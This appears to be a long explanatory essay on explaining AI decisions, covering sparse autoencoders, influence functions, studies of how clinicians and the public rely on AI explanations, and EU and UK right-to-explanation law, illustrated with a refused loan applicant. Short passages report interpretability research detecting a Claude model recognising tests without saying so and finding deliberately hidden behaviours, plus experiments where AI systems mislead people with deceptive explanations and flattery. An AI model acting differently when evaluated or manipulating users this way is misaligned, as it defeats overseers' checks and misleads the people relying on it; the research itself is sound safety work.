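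If "Texas" and "irregular income" are real parts of a model, a second autoencoder trained on the same activations should find them again. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested this on Meta's Llama 3 8B. They trained 131,000-feature autoencoders that differed only in their random starting values, and just 30% of the features were shared.

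An autoencoder's size also affects which features it finds. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) moved features from larger autoencoders into smaller ones and found that some captured information the smaller ones had missed. When they trained autoencoders on the features themselves, the features often split into simpler ones that people could still interpret. So the features are neither a complete list nor the smallest units. Leask and colleagues suggest choosing the size that suits the task.

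This resembles the disagreement between equally good loan models, except that here the explanations differ for a single model. A convincing label doesn't show which explanation is right. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) cites evidence that automatic labelling can produce plausible descriptions even for features from random settings. More reassuringly, it also reports that the features that change from run to run together cover much the same part of the model's activity each time. The different sets of features may divide up the same information differently, as two maps can draw different district boundaries for one city.

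*Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) proposes that, as a minimum standard, independent training runs on unlimited data should give approximately the same features, apart from their order and sign. A method that fails this test can't be reliably finding the model's true concepts, though passing wouldn't prove that it has found them. If a refused applicant is told that "the irregular-income feature caused the refusal", that may be a sound experimental result about one set of features, while another training run would have divided the same activity into two or three features with other names.

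### What researchers use internal explanations for in late 2026

Researchers have become less ambitious about explaining whole models. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), a Google DeepMind team announced that it had moved from reverse-engineering networks to working on problems where it could measure whether its tools helped. Nanda (2025), in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, drew on an Anthropic study of whether a Claude model could tell it was being tested. In that study, steering, which adds a fixed pattern to the model's activity, worked better than more complex methods.

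Anthropic's team has since made a similar change. According to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), the team used to focus mainly on breaking models down into parts and describing how all the parts interact. It now favours work likely to affect safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, such as detecting misbehaviour that a model's text doesn't mention and finding the causes of incidents. One reason is that newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so reading their text reveals less.

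*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer tool that translates activations into English. The researchers trained one language model to describe an activation and another to rebuild the activation from that description. In pre-release checks of Claude Opus 4.6, the tool revealed cases where the model treated a situation as a test without writing that it was one. But the training rewards descriptions for allowing accurate rebuilding, not for being true, so the researchers confirmed their findings with other methods.

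Others doubt that the extra networks are necessary. Cammarata argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers misread the early evidence for superposition. In InceptionV1, an old image network, almost none of the neurons in the last layer made sense. Ordinary improvements to the design made 99–100% of them easy to interpret, with no change in size or training data. If this holds generally, researchers could study a model's own neurons, which don't change each time someone trains a new tool, so the 30% problem would matter much less.

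Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, found that plain neurons steered models about as well as trained methods and helped auditors find behaviours deliberately hidden in a model. But neurons were usually worse at detecting harmful text than classifiers trained on labelled examples. testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, welcomes the work on neurons but notes that outsiders can't tell whether it applies to leading companies' models, because their designs are secret.

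### Tracing an output to the training examples behind it

Even a perfect account of the features wouldn't show where they came from. Influence functions address that question by estimating how an output would change if the developers removed one example from the training data and retrained the model. Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang brought them from statistics to modern machine learning in 2017.

For a model with settings θ, trained on n examples, removing example z changes the output for case x by roughly

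Δf(x) ≈ (1/n) ∇f(x)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

Here ∇L(z) measures how the model's error on z changes as its settings change, ∇f(x) measures the same for its output on x, and H measures how sharply the average training error curves around the current settings. Training example z has a large influence on the output for x if the settings that strongly affect the error on z also strongly affect that output.

Suppose a very simple model estimates the chance that anyone like our applicant will repay as the share of ten similar past customers who repaid. Six did, so the prediction is 0.6. One of the defaults may be a clerical error, so the bank wants to know how the prediction would change without it. With squared error, ½(y − θ)², the slope for a defaulter is 0.6 and H is 1, so the estimated change is 0.6/10 = 0.06, which gives 0.66. Retraining on the other nine customers gives 6/9, or about 0.67.

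For large models, the main obstacle is H. In a network with a billion settings, H would be a table of a billion times a billion numbers, so researchers approximate it. In 2023, Roger Grosse and colleagues at Anthropic did this for language models with up to 52 billion settings. For the larger models, the most influential passages tended to share a theme with the output rather than its exact words. But comparing an output with every passage in the training data still took too much computation, so they searched only part of the data.

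How well the estimates match retraining depends on the model. Koh and Liang found a very close match for logistic regression and a correlation of 0.86 for a small image network. Samyadeep Basu and colleagues later found that estimates for deeper networks were often wrong. One reason is that retraining a deep network with a new random seed can change an output more than removing one example does. In 2022, Juhan Bae and colleagues argued that influence functions for neural networks estimate roughly how the output would change if the developers adjusted the existing model to forget the example while keeping its other predictions nearly the same, rather than if they retrained it without the example.

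Removing many training examples at once gives a clearer signal than removing one. Researchers can train many models on random halves of the data and check whether a method correctly ranks their outputs for a given case. TRAK, a method from 2023, did well on such tests after training only a few models, while earlier methods of similar accuracy needed thousands. Such methods are better suited to asking whether all the records from an old branch caused a decision than whether a single customer's record did.

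### What a doctor or a loan applicant could do with this

Lindsey and colleagues also traced Claude 3.5 Haiku's response to a medical case. They described a woman 30 weeks pregnant with pain in the upper right abdomen, a headache and high blood pressure, and asked which other symptom to check. The model suggested visual disturbances. The graph showed features for preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy that the prompt hadn't named. When the researchers suppressed these features, the model instead suggested checking for loss of appetite, which fits gallbladder and bile-duct disorders, for which it also had active features.

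A doctor who saw this could check whether the suggestion rested on the right diagnosis and whether the model had considered another. But this was a textbook case, and the researchers warn against trusting the model's medical answers without an expert. In a harder case, about a tired man with swollen ankles, the model suggested asking about chest pain, and the researchers couldn't tell from the graph whether it had compared the likely diagnoses. Doctors on a ward don't have such a graph, and for now they would learn more by changing a symptom in the prompt and asking again.

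Our applicant can do even less alone, because patching and tracing require access to the network's internals, which the bank or its supplier controls. An auditor with access could look for a feature that represents religion, suppress it, and see whether refusals become approvals. If they do, the auditor has evidence that religion influenced the refusals, which no refusal letter would contain. If they don't, the auditor can't conclude much, because the information may be spread over features that nobody found. The auditor should also change the religion stated in the application, since that test doesn't require finding the right feature.

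All these experiments intervene on the model, so, like SHAP, they reveal causes of its output, not causes in the world. Suppressing "preeclampsia" changes the model's question but has no effect on the patient. Influence functions have the same limit, because they trace the output to training records, which can be misleading.

They could still show people where to look. A doctor who asked why a model trained on the pneumonia data rated an asthmatic patient as low-risk might get back a list of earlier asthmatic patients who survived. The list wouldn't explain why they survived, but a doctor who opened their files would see that the hospital had sent them straight to intensive care.

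## What people do when an explanation is shown

A doctor who learned that a model's suggestion was based on a diagnosis of preeclampsia could check that diagnosis against the patient's symptoms. Researchers test whether people make such checks by giving one group an AI's answer and another group the same answer with an explanation, then comparing the two groups' decisions.

### Measuring decisions rather than trust

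Suppose a loan officer working alone decides 70 of 100 applications correctly, the bank's model alone decides 80 correctly, and the officer with the model's help decides 76 correctly. The model improves the officer's decisions, but the bank would make fewer mistakes by using the model alone. Real results often follow this pattern. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 doctors diagnosed written cases. Doctors with access to a language model had a median score of 76% and doctors without it 74%, not a significant difference. The language model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it.

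A team's score doesn't show which mistakes people made. To measure overreliance, researchers take the cases where the person was right at first and the AI was wrong, and count how often the person switched to the AI's answer. To measure the opposite mistake, ignoring good advice, they take the cases where the person was wrong at first and the AI was right, and count how often the person didn't switch. An explanation can reduce one of these mistakes and increase the other.

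Many studies instead ask people how much they trust the AI or how good its explanation seems, which is a poor substitute. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), 308 American adults answered factual questions with help from a language model. On a seven-point scale, they rated the model's explanations 5.52 when its answer was right and 5.51 when it was wrong. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which people found written versions of SHAP results more convincing than the SHAP results alone 93% of the time. Reading the written versions didn't affect whether people agreed with the AI.

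### Formulas, heat maps and loan decisions

In early experiments, explanations did not improve decisions as some people had expected. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, asked 3,800 people to predict apartment prices with a model's help. Some saw how the model calculated its predictions, and others saw only the predictions. People who saw a short formula were better at predicting the model's output, but no better at following the model when it was right. Seeing the calculation also made people worse at noticing the model's large mistakes, apparently because it gave them too much to take in. The doctors who found the asthma pattern in the pneumonia model had time to study its curves, but someone making one decision after another may not.

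In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) chose three tasks on which people and the AI were about equally accurate, so that each could correct the other. People working with the AI did better than people or the AI alone, but explanations did not improve their performance further. The explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's recommendation whether it was right or wrong.

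In 2023, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues published an experiment in *JAMA*. According to The Hospitalist, hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states decided whether patients in nine cases of acute respiratory failure had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. The researchers showed AI predictions with heat maps to 226 participants and predictions alone to 231. Some predictions came from models that the researchers had deliberately biased, for example to diagnose pneumonia in anyone aged 80 or over.

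Patient Safety Learning's *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* reports that ordinary AI predictions with heat maps raised clinicians' accuracy 4.4 points above their unaided level, while biased predictions without heat maps lowered it by 11.3 points. With heat maps, the biased predictions lowered accuracy by 9.1 points, which was not a significant improvement. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that the maps gave a clue to the bias by highlighting irrelevant features such as low bone density, but the clinicians' accuracy didn't recover.

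Heat maps also added little when nobody had tampered with the model. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a 2026 review, describes 35 neurosurgeons who each read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% on their own, 87.7% with an AI prediction, and 88.5% with both the prediction and a SmoothGrad heat map. The gain from adding the heat map was not statistically significant.

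The effect of an explanation on loan decisions depends on its kind. In *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025), people approved or refused applications with the help of SHAP values, anchors, counterfactuals or similar past cases. Counterfactuals made people more accurate than SHAP values, which didn't improve accuracy, but people found counterfactuals harder to understand. *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (2025) tested an assistant that answered questions about the reasons for a loan model's advice. People understood and trusted the model more with the assistant than with a dashboard of explanations, but both groups relied on the model too much, especially when the assistant was powered by a language model.

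*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is a meta-analysis of more than 100 experiments, mostly on older kinds of AI. People working with AI did better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI. Adding an explanation made no significant difference to that result.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to find 420 papers on generative AI and combine their results. Again, people working with AI did better than people alone, by 0.53 standard deviations, but worse than either the person or the AI alone, whichever was better, by 0.35. This time, the gains over people alone were larger in experiments where the AI explained itself. This is weak evidence that explanations help, because the analysis compared different experiments, and the AI may have been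 better in those with explanations.

### When a language model gives its reasons

*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) reports one of the largest tests with doctors, in which 101 American radiologists each diagnosed 20 cases with scans. Those who saw GPT-4's diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning scored 12.2 points higher than those who worked without AI, and 7.2 points higher than those who saw a diagnosis with little or no explanation.

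However, GPT-4 was also right more often when it wrote out its reasoning, in 80% of cases instead of 75%. When Spitzer and colleagues kept only the cases that GPT-4 got right in every format or wrong in every format, the reasoning no longer made a significant difference. Some of the 7.2 points therefore probably came from better advice, but the check doesn't prove that the reasoning was useless to the doctors, because it left out cases where the AI's help mattered most.

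*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) studied an assistant that cites medical guidelines, textbooks and case reports. Forty-six physicians working in dermatology answered questions alone, then saw the assistant's answers and citations and answered again. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. With the assistant's help, they changed 110 wrong answers to correct ones, but they also changed 23 correct answers to wrong ones.

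The physicians also judged whether the citations supported the assistant's answer, and this went with large differences in what they did next.

| Situation | Physician saw a supporting citation | Physician saw none |
|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong, assistant right: switched to the right answer | 76.9% | 34.0% |
| Physician right, assistant wrong: kept the right answer | 34.8% | 92.0% |

Giving weight to the citations was sensible, because the assistant was right 92.9% of the time when most of the physicians who rated a question saw support in them, and 65.8% of the time when they didn't. Relying on a citation became a problem when it seemed to support a wrong answer. The 34.8% figure comes from only 23 decisions, though, and physicians who already found an answer convincing may have been more likely to see support for it.

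Training doctors about AI doesn't remove the problem. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial in Pakistan in which 44 doctors who had completed a 20-hour AI course could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For half of the doctors, the researchers planted errors in the recommendations for three of the six cases. Those doctors scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, only about 70% of the participants consulted ChatGPT. The trial had no group that received recommendations without explanations, so it can't show whether the explanations made the errors more harmful.

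Clinicians also ignore good advice. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) tested a language model in 16 Kenyan clinics with more than 9,000 patients. The model issued a red alert when it classified something in the clinician's notes as wrong or harmful. Experts reviewed 1,000 of these alerts and rated 92% as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate. Clinicians fully followed 19.5% and ignored 23.2%, and the experts considered their response unjustified 71.6% of the time. A remedy that only makes people more sceptical could therefore do harm in clinics like these, although the share of patients whose treatment failed didn't differ significantly between clinicians with and without the model.

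*Fostering Appropriate Reliance* shows most clearly how reasons affect the public. Participants saw eight answers, four of them wrong, and nobody told them whether their own answers were correct.

| What came with the answer | Agreed when it was right | Agreed when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Links to sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Both | 79.9% | 76.9% |

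People often agreed with wrong answers shown on their own because the researchers chose questions that most people got wrong. Explanations increased agreement with both right and wrong answers. Sources without an explanation increased agreement with right answers and reduced it with wrong ones.

An explanation that makes people agree more with all of an AI's answers looks helpful when the AI is usually right, which may account for some of the conflict between studies. When half of the AI's answers were wrong, explanations raised overall accuracy only from 44.5% to 47.7%. If people had behaved the same way with an AI that was right 90% of the time, accuracy would have risen from about 63% to 72%. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) found that explanations raised the share of correct advice that people followed from 69.9% to 74.6%, but did not measurably change how often they overrode wrong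 advice. The paper warns that this doesn't mean explanations helped people tell good advice from bad.

Marusich and colleagues found that explanations didn't make people's decisions more accurate. They asked 320 people to predict whether someone earned above a certain amount or whether a student would pass a class. A neutral written explanation made people follow GPT-4o's predictions more often, but much of the increase seemed to come from people following wrong predictions. Telling GPT-4o to write more persuasively didn't improve decisions either.

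*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) reports an exception for questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. People scored 72.5% with a language model's explanations and 48.5% with only its answers, while the model alone scored 60%. With explanations, people also correctly answered 47.5% of the questions the model got wrong, more than with any other kind of help in the experiment.

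### Whether fluent wrong reasons do more harm than bare answers

Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI*, tested how false explanations affect belief in an experiment with 1,192 people. Participants rated how true news headlines and trivia statements were on a five-point scale, saw an AI's verdict, and could then change their rating. A wrong verdict without an explanation raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points, and a false explanation raised it by another 0.32. For true headlines, a wrong verdict alone lowered belief by 1.72 points, and a false explanation lowered it by another 0.72. People who scored well on a test of careful thinking were not significantly better protected. The researchers had selected the better explanations, so the experiment shows what a deliberate deceiver could achieve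 rather than how much an ordinary error misleads people.

A conversation can be even more persuasive. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had 420 students answer reasoning questions. For each student, they then picked a question the student had answered correctly, with an average confidence of 95%, and had an AI argue for the wrong answer. The AI persuaded 42% of students in conversation, compared with 17% when it only stated the wrong answer. But the AI used more than reasons in conversation, and flattery was the tactic most associated with success across the experiments.

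A wrong AI answer can also badly mislead people when it comes without an explanation. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms after seeing a suggested category that they believed came from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced readers. In the study by Spitzer and colleagues, radiologists followed wrong diagnoses about 30% of the time when shown step-by-step reasoning, and about as often when shown little or no explanation. Fluent reasons often make a wrong answer more convincing, but the effect is much weaker for some experts and tasks.

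### When checking is cheap

One theory of these differences is that an explanation helps when it makes the AI's answer easier to check, and that people otherwise treat it as a sign that the AI is competent. In 2023, Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues tested this with mazes. On hard mazes, people relied less on wrong answers when the AI gave an explanation that was easier to check than the maze was to solve. On easy mazes, explanations made little difference because people could check the answer without them.

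The LSAT result fits this theory, because the question contains everything needed to check an argument. Danry and colleagues likewise found that people believed false headlines less when the AI's explanation didn't logically support its verdict. Some explanations in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance* contradicted themselves. One answer included the claim that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. People agreed with 69.7% of wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself, and 83.3% when it didn't.

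Heat maps and SHAP values are harder to check. A loan officer who reads that irregular income accounts for −35 points has nothing in the file to compare with that number. If the officer instead reads that the model counted three debts, the officer can look up whose debts they are. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites evidence that people defer more to AI as its advice gets harder to verify.

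Even an easy check helps only if people make it, and many don't. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance*, 189 of the 308 participants never clicked on a source. When the AI was wrong, those who clicked answered correctly 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who had sources but didn't click, so most people who checked still got the answer wrong. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that few people in other studies inspect the evidence either.

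### Attempts to make people more careful

Showing people the AI's uncertainty has had mixed results. In the LSAT experiment, people who saw the model's probabilities scored 47.0%, slightly below those who saw only its answers. An earlier study by Marusich and others found that information about uncertainty improved decisions. A confidence figure can help only if it tends to be lower when the AI is wrong and if people have some other way to decide. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, from Lahore University of Management Sciences, describes a trial due to start in January 2026 that combines colour-coded confidence with reminders of the AI's general accuracy.

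Asking people to decide before they see the AI's answer should make them compare the two. In 2021, Zana Buçinca and colleagues found that people relied less on wrong advice when they had to decide first, wait for the advice or ask for it than when the advice and an explanation simply appeared. They also liked these designs less. But deciding first does little to protect people from a persuasive argument. The physicians in the study by Chanda and colleagues had recorded their own answers, yet they abandoned a correct answer in 15 of the 23 cases where a citation seemed to support the assistant's wrong one. The students whom Jones and colleagues tested had also committed to an answer first. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a trial in which doctors diagnosed better with AI than with conventional resources, whether the AI gave its opinion before or after the doctors gave theirs.

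In 2024, Chenglei Si and colleagues had a language model explain why a claim might be true and why it might be false. This reduced overreliance compared with a one-sided explanation, but people did no better than with ordinary search results. Spitzer and colleagues tested a list of alternatives rather than arguments for and against, giving some radiologists five possible diagnoses, each with a short justification. When the top diagnosis was wrong, these radiologists followed it 63% to 80% of the time, far more often than radiologists given step-by-step reasoning followed a wrong diagnosis.

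Feedback made the largest difference in the experiments by Jones and colleagues. When students learned the correct answer after each conversation, an AI that had been right four times then talked 67% of them out of a correct answer, compared with 21% for an AI that had been wrong four times. Without feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, which didn't differ significantly. People began with high trust and lost it only when they had evidence of mistakes.

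A bank can't easily give loan officers prompt feedback on their decisions, because defaults can take years to appear. It could mix in old applications whose outcomes it knows and tell officers the results straight away. These wouldn't include people the bank had refused, but they would give officers practice in noticing when the model is wrong.

### What refused applicants do with their reasons

The people in these experiments were judging claims or making decisions about someone else, whereas refused applicants have to work out from a letter what to change or dispute.

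*An Actionability Assessment Tool for Explainable AI* (2024) offers a short questionnaire for rating whether an explanation helps someone act. The researchers tested it on online workers, who read about invented loan applicants and employees. Its scores differed between types of explanation in ways that matched people's own judgements. But the workers only imagined being refused and didn't have to act on the explanation, for example by finding a steadier job, so their ratings can't show whether a real applicant would succeed in doing so.

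There is better evidence that real borrowers respond to information about their credit. Tatiana Homonoff, Rourke O'Brien and Abigail Sussman ran an experiment with more than 400,000 student loan borrowers, and told some of them that they could look up their credit score. Those borrowers made fewer late payments, and their scores rose. However, they received a score rather than reasons, and the lender hadn't recently refused them.

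The bank could test whether our applicant understands a letter that gives irregular income as the main reason by asking whether regular income alone would be enough for approval. An applicant who says yes has misunderstood the model, even if the letter seemed clear. To test whether applicants can use the reasons they are given, the bank could randomly send some of them its usual letter and others a letter that also lists the debts on file and the combinations of changes that would lead to approval. It could then compare how many in each group corrected an error, reapplied and got the loan.

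## The right to an explanation in European and British law

European Union law restricts what lenders can write to applicants they refuse. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, gives people rights against controllers, the organisations that decide why and how to use their personal data. Newer laws on credit and AI add to those rights, but each has its own conditions. Whether our applicant can demand an explanation depends partly on how the bank made its decision.

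### Decisions that a computer makes alone

Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions that a computer makes without human involvement and that have legal or similarly significant effects on someone. The automatic refusal of an online credit application is one of the GDPR's examples. A controller may automate such a decision only if this is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. A controller that relies on a contract or consent must let the person ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

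People can't make much use of those rights without knowing what happened, so Article 15(1)(h) lets them ask whether a controller has made such a decision about them. If it has, the controller must give them "meaningful information about the logic involved" and tell them the significance and expected consequences of the processing. It normally has one month to reply.

Our applicant has this right if the bank's computer refuses everyone who scores below 50. If a loan officer sees the score and then decides, the right depends on what the officer contributes to the decision. In April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal heard a case about drivers whose accounts Uber had deactivated after its software flagged possible fraud. Uber argued that its staff had reviewed the cases, but the court wasn't convinced that their involvement was much more than symbolic, and ordered Uber to explain its decisions.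 Six months later, a lower court ordered Uber to pay €584,000 in penalties for failing to comply. A bank whose officers almost always follow the score could face the same finding.

### How the courts settled whether the right existed

For years, lawyers disagreed about whether the GDPR gave people a right to an explanation of an individual decision. The phrase "an explanation of the decision reached" appears only in recital 71, and recitals guide how a law is interpreted but aren't binding. In 2017, Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi argued that the binding articles entitled people only to a general description of how a system works. Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles replied that information is meaningful only if it helps people use their other rights, such as the right to contest a decision. The same year, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Chris Russell proposed counterfactual explanations,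 partly as a way for companies to help people whichever side was right.

Credit agencies also argued that they only calculated scores and left the decisions to lenders. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gave one refused applicant a score and a rough outline of its method, but withheld the inputs and their weights as trade secrets. In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the applicant might get no explanation, because the agency would not have made the decision and the lender would not know how the agency had calculated the score. The Court did not say how strongly a lender must rely on the score, so it remains arguable whether the ruling applies when a loan officer sometimes overrides it.

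### The ten-euro phone contract

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union clarified what the explanation must contain. An Austrian mobile phone operator had refused a woman known as CK a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet rated her not creditworthy. The agency explained only that it had given "equal weighting" to certain socio-demographic data. It also sent her a score that showed very good credit standing, the opposite of what it had told the operator.

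In 2019, an Austrian court found that the agency had broken the GDPR. The City of Vienna was responsible for enforcing that judgment, but it decided that the agency had done enough, although CK had learned nothing new. CK went to court again, and this time the court asked an expert what the agency should disclose. The expert listed four things:

- the personal data that the agency had used
- the mathematical formula
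- the value that CK received for each factor
- the ranges within which different data receive the same value

The expert also wanted the agency to list the scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after CK's, so that CK could check whether the explanation was true.

The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that CK had "a genuine right to an explanation". A controller must describe "the procedure and principles actually applied", concisely and in plain language, so that people can understand which of their data it used. It must do so even if the calculation is complicated. Providing a complex formula or describing every step isn't enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. The Court suggested that telling people how far different personal data would have changed the result might be enough. It also ruled that the agency had to explain why the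 score it sent CK differed from the one behind the refusal.

The words "actually applied" make faithfulness a legal requirement. If our bank based its letter on LIME's wide fit, 12.5 + 35a + 25b, it would describe a formula that it never used. It could follow the Court's suggestion by telling the applicant:

- With regular income and your present debts, you would have scored 40, and we would still have refused.
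- With no debts and your present income, you would have scored 30, and we would still have refused.
- With regular income and no debts, you would have scored 80, and we would have approved the loan.

These three sentences show that the two features work together, which a list of reasons would not. A letter containing only the last sentence might also satisfy a court, but the applicant would learn less from it, and a single counterfactual is often poor evidence for contesting a refusal. The bank's actual formula is short enough for many applicants to use, and the Court objected only to sending a complex formula without further explanation.

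The judgment is weaker on whether people can check an explanation. The Austrian court had worried that the right would be worthless if a controller could give false information. The Court of Justice confirmed that people may see their personal data and check that it is correct, but it didn't adopt the expert's idea of a list of comparison scores. Our applicant could therefore get a clear letter and have no way to tell whether it describes the model the bank used. A data protection authority could find out, because the GDPR lets it demand all the information it needs for its work.

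The Court similarly ruled that a company can't refuse to give an explanation just because it thinks the explanation would reveal a trade secret. It must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the person may see. The Court also ruled that the GDPR doesn't allow a blanket rule like Austria's, which generally denied people access when a trade secret was at stake. This protects people from unfounded claims of secrecy, but it can be slow. More than five years passed between the Austrian judgment in CK's favour and the ruling on what the agency had to tell her.

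### A broader right for borrowers

Since 20 November 2026, borrowers have had a right to an explanation under Article 18(8) of the Consumer Credit Directive, Directive (EU) 2023/2225, which EU countries must write into national law. The right applies whenever a lender's assessment of creditworthiness "involves" automated processing of personal data. It therefore covers decisions by a loan officer who considers a score along with other evidence. The GDPR right may not apply in that case.

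The applicant can ask for a clear and comprehensible explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the automated processing and how it affected the decision. The applicant can also give their point of view and ask the lender to review both the assessment and the decision. A lender that refuses an applicant must tell them that it used automated processing and that they have a right to a human assessment.

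Górski (2026) points out in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law* that Article 18(3) also requires lenders to use relevant and accurate information about income, expenses and other financial circumstances. The information must also be necessary and proportionate to the loan. An applicant whose file lists somebody else's debts can therefore object that the assessment broke Article 18(3), even if they know nothing about the model.

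The reviewer works for the same lender, though, and may see the same score. To limit overreliance on the score, the reviewer should check the applicant's evidence first. The directive is also limited in scope, generally covering consumer loans of up to €100,000 but not mortgages or business loans.

### What the AI Act adds

The strictest duties in the EU's AI Act of 2024 apply to "high-risk" systems, which Annex III lists by use, including credit scoring and hiring. Articles 13 and 14 concern the people who use these systems, such as our loan officer. Article 13 requires the provider, usually the developer, to make the system transparent enough for the organisation using it to interpret its outputs. The provider must also supply instructions that cover the system's accuracy, its limitations and, where relevant, its ability to provide information that explains its outputs.

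Article 14 requires providers to design systems so that human overseers can interpret an output correctly, override it, and stay aware of their tendency to rely on it too much. That awareness may not protect them, since planted errors misled even the doctors trained in AI in the Pakistani trial. A provider could probably comply with Article 14 by adding an explanation tool that doesn't improve anyone's decisions.

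Article 86 of the AI Act gives a person affected by a decision the right to ask the organisation that made it for "clear and meaningful explanations" (AI Act Service Desk, *Article 86*). The right applies if the organisation used the output of an Annex III system to make the decision, the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on the person, and the person considers that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation has to explain the AI system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. Like the credit directive, Article 86 covers decisions that people make with a system's help.

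Article 86 of the AI Act does little for patients. It covers only the uses listed in Annex III, and an AI system that reads medical scans usually counts as high-risk under a separate route, because it is a medical device. Annex III does, however, include systems that decide which emergency patients to treat first.

### A right that applies but has no effect yet

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed many of the AI Act's high-risk rules, partly because technical standards were late. The amended Article 113 delays Sections 1, 2 and 3 of Chapter III until 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems. This includes Articles 13 and 14, which are in Section 2. For AI in medical devices, those two articles apply from 2 August 2028.

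Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026, the Act's general starting date, because it is in Chapter IX, which the regulation did not postpone. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the rule that makes a system high-risk, Article 6, is in the postponed Section 1. Until December 2027, therefore, no system is legally high-risk, and no one can use Article 86 to request an explanation. The European Commission's *AI Omnibus Q&A session* (2025) gave this interpretation when the regulation was still a proposal, and the final text postpones the same sections. Annex III already lists credit scoring, but that list takes effect only through Article 6.

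Many existing models may stay outside the Act even after that date. Under the amended Article 111(2), the Act applies to operators of a high-risk system already in use by then only if the system's design changes significantly afterwards. Our bank could keep its present model for years without having to give anyone an explanation under Article 86. The regulation doesn't make clear whether retraining the same formula on new customers would count as a significant change. Systems intended for use by public authorities, however, must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

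Article 86 also applies only "to the extent" that other EU laws don't already provide the same right. Górski concludes that it doesn't apply to credit scoring, since the credit directive already covers explanations. This is right for most consumer loans but probably too broad. Article 86 could fill a gap for a self-employed plumber who wants a business loan, because he can't use the credit directive, and can't use the GDPR right if a loan officer really makes the decision. An opinion piece from AlgoSoc, written shortly before the AI Act was adopted, questions the new right's added value if the GDPR already contains one, but argues that it could still be useful.

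In *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), the European consumer organisation BEUC asks the EU for guidelines on Article 86. It wants companies to explain significant decisions without waiting for a request, and to say why promptly if they think they owe no explanation. People could then use what they learned to complain to the authority that supervises AI systems. BEUC also expects explanations to help people discover that a company used biased data or had no effective human oversight. That is too much to expect from an account of one decision. Our applicant could not learn from SHAP values or a counterfactual whether the training data were biased, and an auditor would have to examine many decisions to find out.

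### British law after 2025

Britain kept its own version of the GDPR when it left the EU, and the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaces Article 22 of that version with looser rules. In the EU, a controller can automate a significant decision only under one of the three exceptions. The British Act generally permits these decisions if the controller provides safeguards, but keeps stricter conditions for those that use sensitive data, such as health, religion or ethnicity. A bank that recorded applicants' long illnesses would therefore face more restrictions than one that recorded only income and debts.

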